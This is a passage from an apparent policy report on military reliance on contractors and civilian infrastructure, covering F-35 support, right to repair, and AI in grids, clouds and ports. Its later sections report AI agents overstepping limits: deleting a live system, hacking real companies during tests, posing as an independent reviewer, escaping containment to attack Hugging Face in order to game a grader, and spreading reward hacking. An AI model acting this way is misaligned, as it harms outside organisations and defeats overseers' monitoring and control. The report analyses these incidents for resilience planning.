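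NotPetya's makers had little control over it after releasing it, and it even infected Rosneft and Gazprom, two of Russia's largest state-owned companies. But it was not AI and could not respond to the people repairing the damage, so Maersk's machines stayed fixed once the company had disconnected and rebuilt them. An AI system that could watch the recovery and interfere with it would be much harder to deal with, particularly if the carrier had given it authority over port or fleet planning.

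Some protection would be cheap. A carrier can keep a recent copy of its domain controller disconnected from the network, so that recovery does not depend on a copy surviving by luck, as one did when a power cut in Ghana took it offline. Military units could likewise keep offline records of which parts are in each container and which ship is carrying it. A brigade could then start looking for its parts before the carrier's tracking system came back.

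## Who controls the software that keeps weapons working?

Lockheed Martin and the US government control most of the software that keeps the F-35 working, the main new fighter of the United States and many of its allies. Lockheed Martin, which builds the aircraft, keeps much of the technical data needed to repair it. Laboratories in the United States program the files that let it recognise enemy radars. Only Israel has negotiated substantial independence. There is no public evidence that anyone can switch the aircraft off remotely, but an air force that lost this support would find its jets harder to repair and easier to shoot down.

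### What the F-35 needs from the ground

Much of the F-35's support comes through a computer network called ALIS (Autonomic Logistics Information System), which the Pentagon is gradually replacing with a cloud-based network, ODIN (Operational Data Integrated Network). ALIS handles maintenance records, spare parts, training, mission planning and debriefing, according to The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025). Both networks carry new software and mission data to the aircraft, so faulty software or data could affect how it fights. A network failure would not bring down a jet in the air, because neither network connects to the flight controls.

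A mission data file describes the radars, missile systems and other equipment a jet may meet, including how their signals appear to its sensors. The jet compares what it detects with these descriptions, which helps it identify targets while giving off few signals of its own. Planners also use the data to find the "blue line", the route on which enemy defences are least likely to detect the jet. A pilot with an old file might fly into range of a missile battery whose radar the jet could not identify.

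| | What it does | Who produces it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft software | Runs the sensors, weapons and displays | Lockheed Martin and its suppliers | The jet flies with old features and uncorrected faults |
| Mission data file | Describes threats and targets | Laboratories in the United States, with some allied staff | The jet becomes worse at recognising new threats |
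| ALIS or ODIN | Manages maintenance and parts, and delivers updates | Lockheed Martin built ALIS; the Pentagon leads the move to ODIN | Staff struggle to find parts and load new data |

### How an update reaches the aircraft

A new mission data file goes through a cycle:

1. The jets' sensors record signals during flights, and intelligence staff add what they know about enemy equipment.
2. Engineers at a government laboratory program the new file and test it.
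3. The file travels through ALIS or ODIN to a squadron, whose staff load it before a mission.
4. After landing, staff download the jet's recordings, and pilots report how well the file worked. The laboratory can then improve the next one.

One laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, with about 90 people, serves Australia, Canada and Britain. These allies pay for the work but don't fully control it. American policy forbids them to run independent tests outside the continental United States and reserves some tasks for US citizens. Bill Sweetman, an aviation writer quoted in TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* (March 2025), says Britain asked for its own laboratory and the United States finally refused in 2009. Italy's air force has produced a file for its own fleet, so allied staff can do some of the work.

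Lockheed Martin supplies the F-35's own software, and the jet probably checks a digital signature before running it. Only someone with a secret key can create a valid signature, so the check shows that the software came from the keyholder and that nobody has altered it since. The F-35's design is classified, so The Aviationist's *No, You Can’t Just ‘Jailbreak’ the F-35* (2026) infers these protections from normal practice in military electronics.

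### A day, a month and a year without support

No official has published a timetable for how an F-35 would decline without support. After a day, the difference would probably be small, because the jet would still have its software and the squadron would still have its latest mission data file. Some aircraft might already be waiting for parts.

After a month, the file might still be adequate for peacetime patrols, but Sweetman says that updates must be "rapid and frequent" during a conflict. If the enemy changed its radar signals in the first week, the file could be out of date in the second. Repairs would also become harder, because Lockheed Martin and its suppliers seal many electronic units, which have to go back to approved facilities. A squadron without a spare would have to take the unit from another jet.

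Predictions of a squadron's condition after a year depend on which support it has lost. The Aviationist expects a "gradual erosion" of capability without updates, in which the aircraft could still fly but would be less likely to survive against modern defences. TWZ expects jets to become unusable much sooner if the operator also loses parts and maintenance. Both could be right, because a jet can fly with old software but not without a working engine. Neither outlet gives a number of days, and nobody has publicly tested a squadron under these conditions.

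### Readiness when support is available

American F-35s have trouble staying ready even with full access to their suppliers. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time aircraft with US units could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 per cent in fiscal 2021 to 44 per cent in fiscal 2025. The share of time they could perform all their missions fell from 38 to 25 per cent.

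Late software was part of the reason, according to Air Force officials, who told GAO that the programme had accepted new jets in 2025 that could not perform missions because their software was not ready. They also blamed scarce parts and corrosion, and GAO did not calculate how much each contributed. The software trouble had begun earlier. *US has accepted 36 upgraded F-35s since lifting delivery pause* (Losey, 2024) reported that the Pentagon was withholding $5 million per jet until the new aircraft could fly in combat.

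Missing technical data slows repairs. Military maintainers cannot fix some serious corrosion without contractors, and say there are too few of them to keep up. Programme officials told GAO in 2023 that they had never started many planned maintenance projects because the data cost too much or negotiations took too long. The programme's recovery plan needs $13.7 billion more than the armed forces had expected to spend through fiscal 2031. It aims to raise the 44 per cent rate to 80 per cent by 2030, but does not resolve the problem of access to technical data.

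Auditors found that the Pentagon did not know how many F-35 parts it had bought or where they all were. In September 2026 it was investigating how a shipment of parts was diverted. CBS News' *Pentagon probing how shipment of F-35 fighter jet parts was diverted* cites a Bloomberg report that the parts were in China's possession. There is no public evidence that a software fault caused the diversion, but poor records would make any diversion harder to notice.

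Paying Lockheed Martin has not given the Pentagon much control over readiness. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Oversight of Contractor Performance* (2025) found that the department had paid the company $1.7 billion under a June 2024 support contract, although the fleet missed the armed forces' minimum readiness levels. The contract did not require Lockheed Martin to meet them. The military causes some delays itself, which is one reason programme officials prefer to pay for prompt delivery of parts. But they also told GAO that the company had a great deal of leverage in negotiations.

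### Data rights in five weapon programmes

The F-35 is an extreme case of a common problem. Data rights determine how the Pentagon may use and share a contractor's drawings, manuals and software. They depend mainly on who paid for the work. The government has unlimited rights to what it funded alone and narrower rights to what a company developed with its own money.

The law also gives the Pentagon unlimited rights to data for operating and maintaining its equipment, but excludes "detailed manufacturing or process data". For example, a manual might explain how to remove a corroded panel, while the method for making a new one remains the company's property. Companies and officials often disagree about which data belong in the excluded category.

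GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) examined the F-35, the F/A-18 fighter, the Littoral Combat Ship, the Stryker armoured vehicle and the Virginia-class submarine. All five had "vendor lock", meaning the military had to rely on one supplier because it lacked the data or the rights to use another.

The effects included delays and high costs. Maintainers spent more than a decade trying to buy the rights to F/A-18 radio cables, and took cables from grounded jets when supplies ran short. Work on a Littoral Combat Ship's crane stopped for two and a half weeks until the manufacturer could come, a wait that shipyard officials considered quick. The Army could not get unlimited rights to the basic Stryker vehicle's data, so it agreed to pay about $534 million over five years for technical support.

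The auditors chose programmes with known problems, so finding vendor lock in all five does not mean that every weapon has it. In a broader Pentagon survey covering more than 200 programmes, half the respondents reported gaps in data or rights that hindered competition or in-house maintenance.

Who holds the data also matters. The F-35 programme receives official copies from contractors, but these are often out of date. Staff who need current information must pay for access to the contractor's computer systems. If those systems failed, mechanics might be unable to open a repair procedure even though the Pentagon had a legal right to it.

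### The kill switch dispute

In March 2025 the Trump administration abruptly stopped military aid and intelligence for Ukraine. European media then asked whether the United States could remotely disable the F-35s it had sold to allies. Belgium's defence chief, Frederik Vansina, said he had no indication that this was possible. The Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could block the jets by interfering with their electronics from outside.

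Lockheed Martin called the claims rumours and referred journalists to the Swiss and Belgian denials. TWZ asked the Pentagon's F-35 office how the United States could disconnect a country from the programme. The office did not describe a way to do this and promised all users "the full functionality and support they require".

The critics' better argument is that the United States could withhold parts, network access and mission data without needing a secret switch. TWZ made this point, though it found no evidence that a switch exists. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme because Turkey had bought Russian air defences, and blocked delivery of jets and parts that Turkey had paid for. But Turkey was not operating an F-35 fleet at home, so its removal does not show how quickly a working fleet would decline.

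The difference between a kill switch and a loss of support would matter less in a longer war. A kill switch could ground a fleet before its first mission, whereas a country that lost support could keep fighting while it negotiated or looked for parts. That might be enough to get it through a war of a few days, but in a war lasting a year, losing support could be nearly as damaging as a kill switch.

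Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the British think tank RUSI, accepts that the dependence is real but thinks some European governments have a larger problem. If they also rely on American satellites, targeting and munitions, changing the fighter's software would not let them fight alone. Cutting off support would also hurt the United States, because it would break contracts and could damage other allies' trust.

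Israel prepared for this problem before buying its jets. It negotiated the right to operate the jets outside ALIS and ODIN, install its own software and carry out major maintenance at home. But it still gets spare parts from abroad, and the US Air Force lists Israel among the countries its mission data unit serves. Israel is therefore better protected against a network failure than against a long interruption in deliveries.

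The argument resurfaced in February 2026, when Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, said on a podcast that an F-35 could be "jailbroken" like an iPhone. Jailbreaking a phone removes the manufacturer's restrictions on what software it can run. Tuinman gave no details and may have meant only that the Netherlands could try this in an emergency. The Aviationist argues that changing the jet's software would probably require its signing keys and the systems used to build and test new versions.

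Even a successful jailbreak would not produce spare parts. Trevithick (2026) notes in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone* that it might prompt the United States to cut off the supply. Tuinman also made a more modest claim, which is easier to defend, that an F-35 without updates would still be better than other fighters.

### Right to repair in Congress

American forces have related complaints about their own suppliers. In July 2026 the Marine Corps' second most senior officer told Congress that contractors' limits on repair data were causing "significant" problems, as Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026) reported. The Army can sometimes work without a supplier. It scanned a Black Hawk helicopter's fuel-tank fin, which the vendor sells for $14,000, and printed a prototype in 43 days, according to CSIS's *Who Controls the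 Wrench*. Copying the F-35's eight million lines of code would be much harder.

Congress removed right-to-repair provisions from its final defence bill in December 2025, although the Trump administration had supported them, Fox News reported. Similar provisions returned in the bills for fiscal 2027. A House committee approved an amendment that would give the Pentagon "government purpose rights" to technical data and software by default, according to Breaking Defense (2026). These rights generally let the government share the material with other companies for official work, but not for commercial use. A contractor could ask for tighter restrictions if it showed why it needed them.

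The Senate committee's bill would set the same default, as Defense Daily reported. It would also let the military hire other companies for repairs during wars and contingency operations, according to IPO's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY2027 NDAA with Military Right-To-Repair Provisions*.

Defence companies argue that these rights would discourage investment, and their trade group, the Aerospace Industries Association, made this case after the committee votes. Stars and Stripes (2026) warned that negotiators could drop the provisions again. In *Defense Right-to-Repair Proposals Shouldn’t Compromise IP, Innovation, or Safety* (2025), ITIF accepts that troops need repair data but wants companies to keep ownership of technology they funded themselves. This concern is serious for a company that sells similar products to civilian customers, but weaker for a weapon with one buyer,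 because that buyer can agree to pay for the data before choosing a supplier.

The full House passed its bill by 216 to 212 on 22 July. The Senate failed to bring its version to the floor, and by September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate, according to POGO, a watchdog group that supports the right to repair. The issue was still contentious when CSIS published *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (Jovovic, 2026) on 28 October.

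Either bill would help more with a broken part than with a failed software supplier. The Senate's default, as Defense Daily quotes it, applies to software "delivered under a contract". A right to share the delivered program might not help another company fix it if the Pentagon had never ordered the source code, the version that programmers can read and change. The new company would also need the test systems, the signing keys and engineers who understood the aircraft. The default would not give foreign F-35 operators any rights either.

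### A withheld update and a corrupted one

If a contractor lost control of an AI system that helped it produce updates, the updates might stop. The air force would notice and could keep using the last version until the old software or mission data became dangerous. That might take months in peacetime but only days against an enemy that was changing its radars.

A corrupted update could do harm as soon as staff loaded it. A mission data file that left out one type of radar could lead planners to send jets straight past it. A faulty version of ODIN, the F-35's logistics system, could ground healthy aircraft by wrongly showing that their parts had expired, or send scarce parts to the wrong base. Some of these errors would misdirect forces rather than stop them from operating. These examples don't establish whether a supplier could cause such errors deliberately, or whether one has restricted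 service in a war.

Several checks make a corrupted update less likely to reach a jet. One of them, digital signing, stops an outsider from replacing an approved file, but it doesn't guarantee that the file is correct, because an engineer can unknowingly sign a faulty one. Hackers got the NotPetya malware into Maersk through a software company's genuine update service, so customers had no obvious reason to distrust the update.

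Testing can catch mistakes that signing cannot. Engineers can feed recorded radar signals into a copy of the F-35's systems and check that it identifies them correctly. They are most likely to miss faults that appear only in unusual conditions, such as when several new radars operate together. The many versions of the jet in service add to the work, because an update that works on one might fail on another.

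Staged release means giving an update to a few aircraft first and checking for problems before sending it to the rest. It would have prevented most of the damage from CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024, which went to all customers at once. But staging takes time, and during a war a commander might reasonably send a new mission data file to every squadron immediately, because waiting could leave pilots exposed to a known missile system.

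### If AI writes or tests the code

There are no public figures for how much F-35 software AI writes or tests. An AI system that only drafted code could not put it on an aircraft by itself, because people would still have to approve, test and sign it. Any mistake the AI made, or anything it deliberately hid in the code, would have to get past the same checks as a human programmer's work.

Those checks would be weaker if AI did several of the jobs. Suppose reviewers miss one serious fault in ten and the tests independently miss one in ten, so that only one in 100 reaches the aircraft. If the same AI model reviewed the code and designed the tests, it might overlook the same faults both times, and as many as one in ten could get through. Using a different model for each job would help, but perhaps less than expected if developers had trained both on similar code.

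Human approval might not solve the problem either. A military engineer given thousands of lines of AI-written code just before an operation might be no better able to judge it than Microsoft's "digital escorts" were to judge foreign engineers' commands. Over several years, the contractor might also lose the people who knew how to maintain the software without AI. Switching the AI off would then delay updates that squadrons needed.

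AI could strengthen some checks too. It could test many more combinations of radar signals than human testers have time for, or compare a new mission data file with the previous one and flag any known threat that had disappeared. The Pentagon has already tried AI for a simpler job. GAO describes a tool called Odin-Data Rights (unrelated to the F-35's ODIN) that compares the data a contractor delivers with what its contract requires. Officials on the Air Force's T-7 trainer programme thought it was promising but decided not to buy it, and an Army vehicle programme dropped it for cheaper options.

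The safest arrangement would deny the AI that writes the code access to the signing keys and have a separate team run the final tests, using its own recordings of real radar signals. Squadrons could also store the last trusted version of the software and mission data offline. If an update caused trouble, they could return to that version without waiting for the contractor to regain control of its AI.

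## How much control does AI have over these civilian systems today?

AI has the most freedom to act in cloud computing, where some companies let AI tools change live systems. On the grid and in ports, older automation runs much of the equipment, while newer AI mostly reads, plans and advises. The best-documented AI failures of 2025 and 2026 happened on computer networks, and none cut off a base's power or stopped a port.

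An operator may give an AI system authority over a service. Amazon did this with a coding tool, which then deleted part of a service. An AI system may also act without authorization. In 2026, several AI models broke into outside companies' computers during tests run by the models' developers.

### Older automation and newer agents

Automated systems have acted on the grid without human approval for decades. A protective relay measures the current in a power line and, if it is dangerously high, opens a breaker within a fraction of a second, before anyone could approve it. Other programs adjust power stations every few seconds to keep supply equal to demand, and optimisers work out which stations can meet that demand most cheaply without overloading a line. A faulty relay may open its breaker at the wrong moment, but it can't take on a new task, and engineers can list in advance nearly everything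 these systems can do.

An AI agent built on a language model is harder to limit. Someone gives it a goal in ordinary words, and it works out the steps, runs programs, reads the results and tries again. What it can do depends on the accounts and tools it can reach.

| | Older automation that acts alone | Typical work of newer AI |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Relays open breakers; control programs adjust power stations | Reads reports, forecasts demand and helps with planning |
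| Cloud | Programs move work between machines and update address records | Writes code and, with permission, changes live systems |
| Shipping and ports | Autopilots steer ships; driverless vehicles and cranes move containers | Answers customers, predicts arrivals and suggests plans |

In 2025 California's grid operator began a pilot of Genie, a program that uses generative AI to read reports of maintenance outages. The same year PJM, the largest American grid operator, agreed with Google to use AI in processing requests to connect new power plants. The French shipping line CMA CGM signed a €100 million agreement with the AI company Mistral, partly to help its staff answer customers. As announced, none of these projects lets a language model open a breaker or move a crane. Rotterdam's container terminals have had driverless vehicles since the 1990s, but they run on older, more predictable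 software.

A grid engineer who trusted an incorrect AI summary could make a bad decision, but the decision would still be the engineer's. Utilities and ports publish little about their control rooms, so some may have given AI more control than these examples suggest.

### How Kiro deleted a live system

Cloud companies have given agents more authority. Amazon's AI tool Kiro writes and runs code for software engineers. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let it change a live system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A service that shows customers their spending was down for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter gave this account to the Financial Times, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

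Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It blamed a misconfigured role and told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. Kiro normally asks before it acts. But the Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave them the same permissions, and that no second person had to approve the changes.

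These accounts are compatible. A permissions mistake allowed Kiro to delete the system, and Kiro chose deletion as the way to do its job. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have done equal damage. But the permissions don't explain why Kiro chose deletion, which an experienced engineer might have been less likely to do.

The disruption was small mainly because Kiro's access was limited. The spending service failed in only one of AWS's 39 regions, in mainland China, while computing, storage and databases kept working. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the failure. The AWS outage of October 2025 lasted about as long but disrupted far more, because many other programs relied on the database that failed.

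If Kiro had deleted part of a cloud's control plane instead, it could have locked out every program that relied on that control plane. AWS has since required a second engineer's review before anyone changes a live system. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, the Australian Signals Directorate, a government cyber agency, similarly wants people to approve high-impact actions by AI agents in cyber defence. It also wants organisations to give agents more autonomy only as they gain confidence in them.

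Employees told the Financial Times about another outage, involving the AI tool Amazon Q Developer. Amazon denies that a second event affected AWS. One senior employee said the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use for Kiro, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, so such tools will probably get more of this work. A second engineer's review would then matter more, but engineers would have more changes to review and less practice at making them.

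### AI models that broke into real companies

Before releasing an AI model, developers test how well it can hack. They tell it to find secret information on a fictional company's computers and switch off some of the safeguards that normally block an attack. The test environment is supposed to have no connection to the internet.

Some test environments that Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity evaluations, made for several AI developers had internet access by mistake. A fictional company in the tests also had the same name as a real one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched its records after OpenAI reported a similar problem. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed three incidents in July 2026, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September.

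- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company that shared the fictional target's name. It did so in four separate runs, downloading user data and deleting records. Its written reasoning identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it in about an hour, before the repository's own security software removed it. The model then used stolen credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
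- An unreleased research model broke into a company's systems, then stopped after concluding that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 after it was unable to abandon its task.

Anthropic did not find the January incident until August. The incidents it disclosed in July affected three organisations, and the two it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

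In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, and this claim appeared repeatedly in their reasoning. By September Anthropic no longer trusted that explanation. Its researchers had resumed the Mythos 5 run from earlier points after editing the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not change the model's behaviour much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had tended to dismiss evidence that got in the way of the task and had pursued the task recklessly.

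The research model may have stopped only by luck, because it continued its attack in most of the reruns. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two later models still did so about 30 per cent of the time.

Someone monitoring a model by reading its reasoning could also be misled. Anthropic tested several monitors on the incidents, and one that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5's attack, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Monitors that block harmful actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. Anthropic's released models have safeguards that these tests left out, and the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The incidents are therefore fairly weak evidence of how an AI assistant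 in a port office would behave, but they give strong reason to think that a capable model can do real damage for hours before its developer notices.

In a similar incident, Meta's Muse Spark model exploited a weakness in another company's systems. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full account. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic incidents to configuration errors.

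Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May 2026 and, according to Google, stopped each time it determined that the company was real. Google did not consider this misalignment and said the companies suffered no damage (Xinhua, 2026, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*). Irregular told the developers about the incidents in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*), about two months after the Gemini intrusions.

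Mistakes by one testing company exposed outside firms to models from Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI. Buying AI from all four to avoid relying on one supplier would not have protected an army against this failure, because all four used that testing company.

The UK's AI Security Institute had a separate incident in July. It had deliberately given AI agents internet access for its tests, and found that in 19 of 122 attempts they took unapproved actions on the live internet. No known harm resulted. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to persuade volunteers to accept malicious code into their software. When someone warned that the code was harmful, the model used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for it, according to the institute's findings in Willison (2026). Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents, but its September assessment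 did not cover this one.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to May 2026, when agents the company had meant to keep apart began leaving messages for one another in a shared store of software. The agents also found their own way onto the internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security response did not understand how much the agents were communicating.

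On 4 July the agents' heavy activity took the software store out of service. OpenAI closed a route they had been using, rebuilt the store and restarted its hacking tests. By the end of 8 July, agents had a new message board and had regained internet access.

Over the next five days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained control of servers there. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's network and obtained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI found them on 19 July after a security alert, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion. OpenAI says its customers' data and services were unaffected.

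Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigators, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

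The agents attacked Hugging Face's systems to try to pass a test. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that marked their work. The attack did not improve their scores. An AI system could enter a utility's network for a similarly trivial reason, if it expected to find something useful there, and damage equipment without aiming to harm the utility or the base it served.

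The failed repair also matters for military buffers. Maersk's repairs after NotPetya lasted, but OpenAI's held for less than a day. OpenAI had not understood the problem, so it restarted the tests with new agents. The old agents had not survived to resist the repair. A utility that knew its AI was causing a blackout would presumably keep the AI off if it could run the grid without it.

Agents have also caused trouble outside hacking tests. Willison describes OpenAI agents that spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages through public wikis during what was apparently a web research test. Australia's prime minister said an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to non-public files on a government health statistics site. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that this may not have been a hack, because the site's own code directed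 visitors to an open page.

### Whether agents fail separately

A cloud company might run many agents and expect them to catch one another's mistakes, which works best if the agents fail for unrelated reasons. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was faulty. An agent could pass that test only by cheating in a way the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. When they could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

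Suppose two agents each have a 7 per cent chance of cheating. If they work separately, the chance that both cheat is about 0.5 per cent. If the second agent cheats 94 per cent of the time after seeing the first one's cheating accepted, the chance rises to about 6.6 per cent, or 13 times as high.

Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Agents could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the test, and 34 per cent of those that saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

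Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share cheating after three rounds was only 12 per cent.

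Cheating didn't always spread. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the experiments, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the figures don't show how often cheating would start in a real company.

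Still, the agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved similarly. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. Agents at two separate utilities would not normally see each other's work, so a failure at one should not spread to the other. But a software supplier might collect fixes that had passed its checks and offer them to all its customers' agents, which could spread a bad fix from one utility to the next.

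### Which incidents were losses of control

The deletion by Kiro was an accident rather than a loss of control, because there is no sign that the engineers had trouble correcting or stopping the tool afterwards.

The Claude incidents are harder to classify. Anthropic could have switched the models off at any time but did not know it needed to. Mythos 5's attack meets two of the three conditions in *The Missing Boundary*, since it changed something outside and nothing at Anthropic interrupted it. It is less clear that the attack meets the third condition, that the action was unauthorised, because the instructions set no limits on where the model could search. Google's incidents are weaker candidates because Gemini stopped by itself.

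OpenAI's agents are the clearest case of loss of control. They got around the barriers meant to contain them, and an alert exposed them 11 days after the tests restarted. During that time OpenAI could not reliably direct or correct them. It regained control after it found out and began stopping the tests, so the loss was temporary. On Stix and colleagues' scale it would probably count only as a deviation, because the known damage was limited and the agents were fairly easy to stop once found.

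### How close each sector is to outlasting a military buffer

To leave military bases without power, an AI failure on the grid would have to outlast the one or two weeks of backup power that bases are supposed to have. An AI system would need to control breakers across a wide area, and crews would have to be unable to work them by hand. The known uses of language models on the grid don't give them anything close to that control. A base whose generator failed to start would be vulnerable much sooner, but this is true of any blackout, whether or not AI caused it.

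Agents may gain more control over equipment in the next few years. Anthropic is previewing a standard for AI agents that operate physical devices, though its first users are research laboratories and advanced manufacturers, not utilities.

An AI system could break into a utility without being given access. A US Senate letter to Meta, published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), warned that weak testing rules could let a future model compromise critical infrastructure. OpenAI's agents gained wide access at Hugging Face within days, while Volt Typhoon spent nine months working towards a water company's controls. The two cases are not really comparable, because Hugging Face's servers are connected to the internet by design, whereas a utility should keep its breakers on a separate network, and the Volt Typhoon hackers were trying to stay hidden.

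In shipping, cargo already at sea and stocks ashore could cover most of an outage as long as Maersk's. An AI system that answers customers could not stop a carrier for that long. A system that planned loading for many ports might be able to if staff had forgotten how to plan by hand. Even then, the army could reroute some of its cargo to ports that used different software.

The danger is much closer in cloud computing. Stored data on enemy positions may be useful for only an hour, and Kiro's deletion kept a service down for 13 hours. Even an AI failure no longer than that could outlast the data's usefulness if it hit the program that keeps the data current. The military's secret clouds are isolated, which would keep out a tool working in the public cloud, but less sensitive military work depends more on the supplier to limit what its agents can delete.

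## Can an outside supplier redirect military power as well as cut it off?

Suppliers have already changed which forces can use a service and what those forces can do with it. In February 2026 SpaceX cut Russian troops off from Starlink, its satellite internet network, while Ukrainian troops kept using it. People made that decision, as in every other known case. There is no public record of an AI system redirecting an armed force through a civilian service.

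To disable a service, something only has to fail. Redirecting is more demanding, because the service has to keep working while its aims, data or permissions change. A supplier, or anyone who gained control of the supplier's systems, could do this in four ways:

- Choose who gets service. A satellite company could switch off one army's terminals and leave its enemy's working.
- Alter the data on which commanders act. A map could show a bridge as intact after a flood had destroyed it, or an F-35's mission data file could leave out a radar.
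- Change priorities in a queue. A depot's software could send every spare engine to one squadron while telling the others that theirs were on the way.
- Change how supplied software behaves. A new version of a planning program could favour different routes or refuse certain requests.

A change to data, a queue or software may go unnoticed until somebody checks it against an independent source, for example by inspecting the bridge in person.

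### Satellite links in Ukraine and a cloud in Israel

| Event | Who decided | How fast it took effect | What the force did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Viasat, February 2022 | Russian state hackers, according to the United States, Britain and the EU | Within hours | Ukraine's army used landlines, and later Starlink |
| No Starlink coverage off Crimea, September 2022 | Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX | As soon as the drones left the covered area | Ukraine lost the drones, but attacked the same fleet in October |
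| Global Starlink outage, July 2025 | Nobody; SpaceX's internal software failed | At once, for about two and a half hours | Drone crews worked without sending video to their commanders |
| Microsoft's withdrawal from an Israeli unit, September 2025 | Microsoft's management | Seven weeks after press reports | The unit had reportedly already moved its data |
| Block on Russian Starlink terminals, February 2026 | SpaceX, working with Ukraine | Within days | Russian units looked for other links |

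Viasat, an American satellite company, provided internet service to Ukraine's armed forces and to homes and businesses across Europe. About an hour before the Russian invasion, hackers entered the network that managed customers' modems and used genuine management commands to overwrite part of the modems' memory. Tens of thousands of modems stopped working, and a German manufacturer lost its remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines.

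A Ukrainian official, Victor Zhora, at first described a huge loss of communications. He later explained that the army had mainly used landlines and kept the satellite modems as a backup, so the military damage was probably smaller than early reports suggested. The hackers had reached the kind of system they would have needed for a subtler attack, such as cutting off chosen units and leaving the rest connected, but there is no evidence that they tried.

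Starlink soon became Ukraine's main replacement. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards Russian warships in Crimea, but they lost their connection on the way and washed ashore. Musk said he had refused a request to extend coverage to Sevastopol because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, stresses that Ukraine had no standing to compel him. The drones' terminals were not faulty and would have worked in the area SpaceX covered, so Musk's decision about coverage determined where Ukraine could attack with the drones.

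Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers that autumn to cut existing service in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is right, this case is more serious than Crimea, because troops would have planned around a link they already had.

The global Starlink outage of July 2025 was an ordinary failure that affected every customer. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said Starlink had gone down along the whole front. Drones could still fly, but commanders could not watch the drones' video, which made it harder to coordinate attacks.

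SpaceX's 2026 block on terminals used by Russian troops is the clearest case of redirection. The troops had been getting terminals through intermediaries and fitting some to attack drones. SpaceX first limited how fast a terminal could move while connected, which affected terminals on drones but not those used by soldiers in trenches. It then allowed only terminals on an approved list to work in Ukraine. The Ukrainian government collected the registrations, and some Ukrainian users lost service because nobody had registered their terminals in time.

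Ukrainian forces counterattacked in the south soon afterwards. Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War thought the Ukrainians had taken advantage of the disruption, although it is hard to separate its effect from everything else happening at the front. The approved list let SpaceX choose very precisely whom to cut off. Anyone who could edit it might have cut off a single Ukrainian brigade, whose soldiers might have assumed that their own registration had gone wrong.

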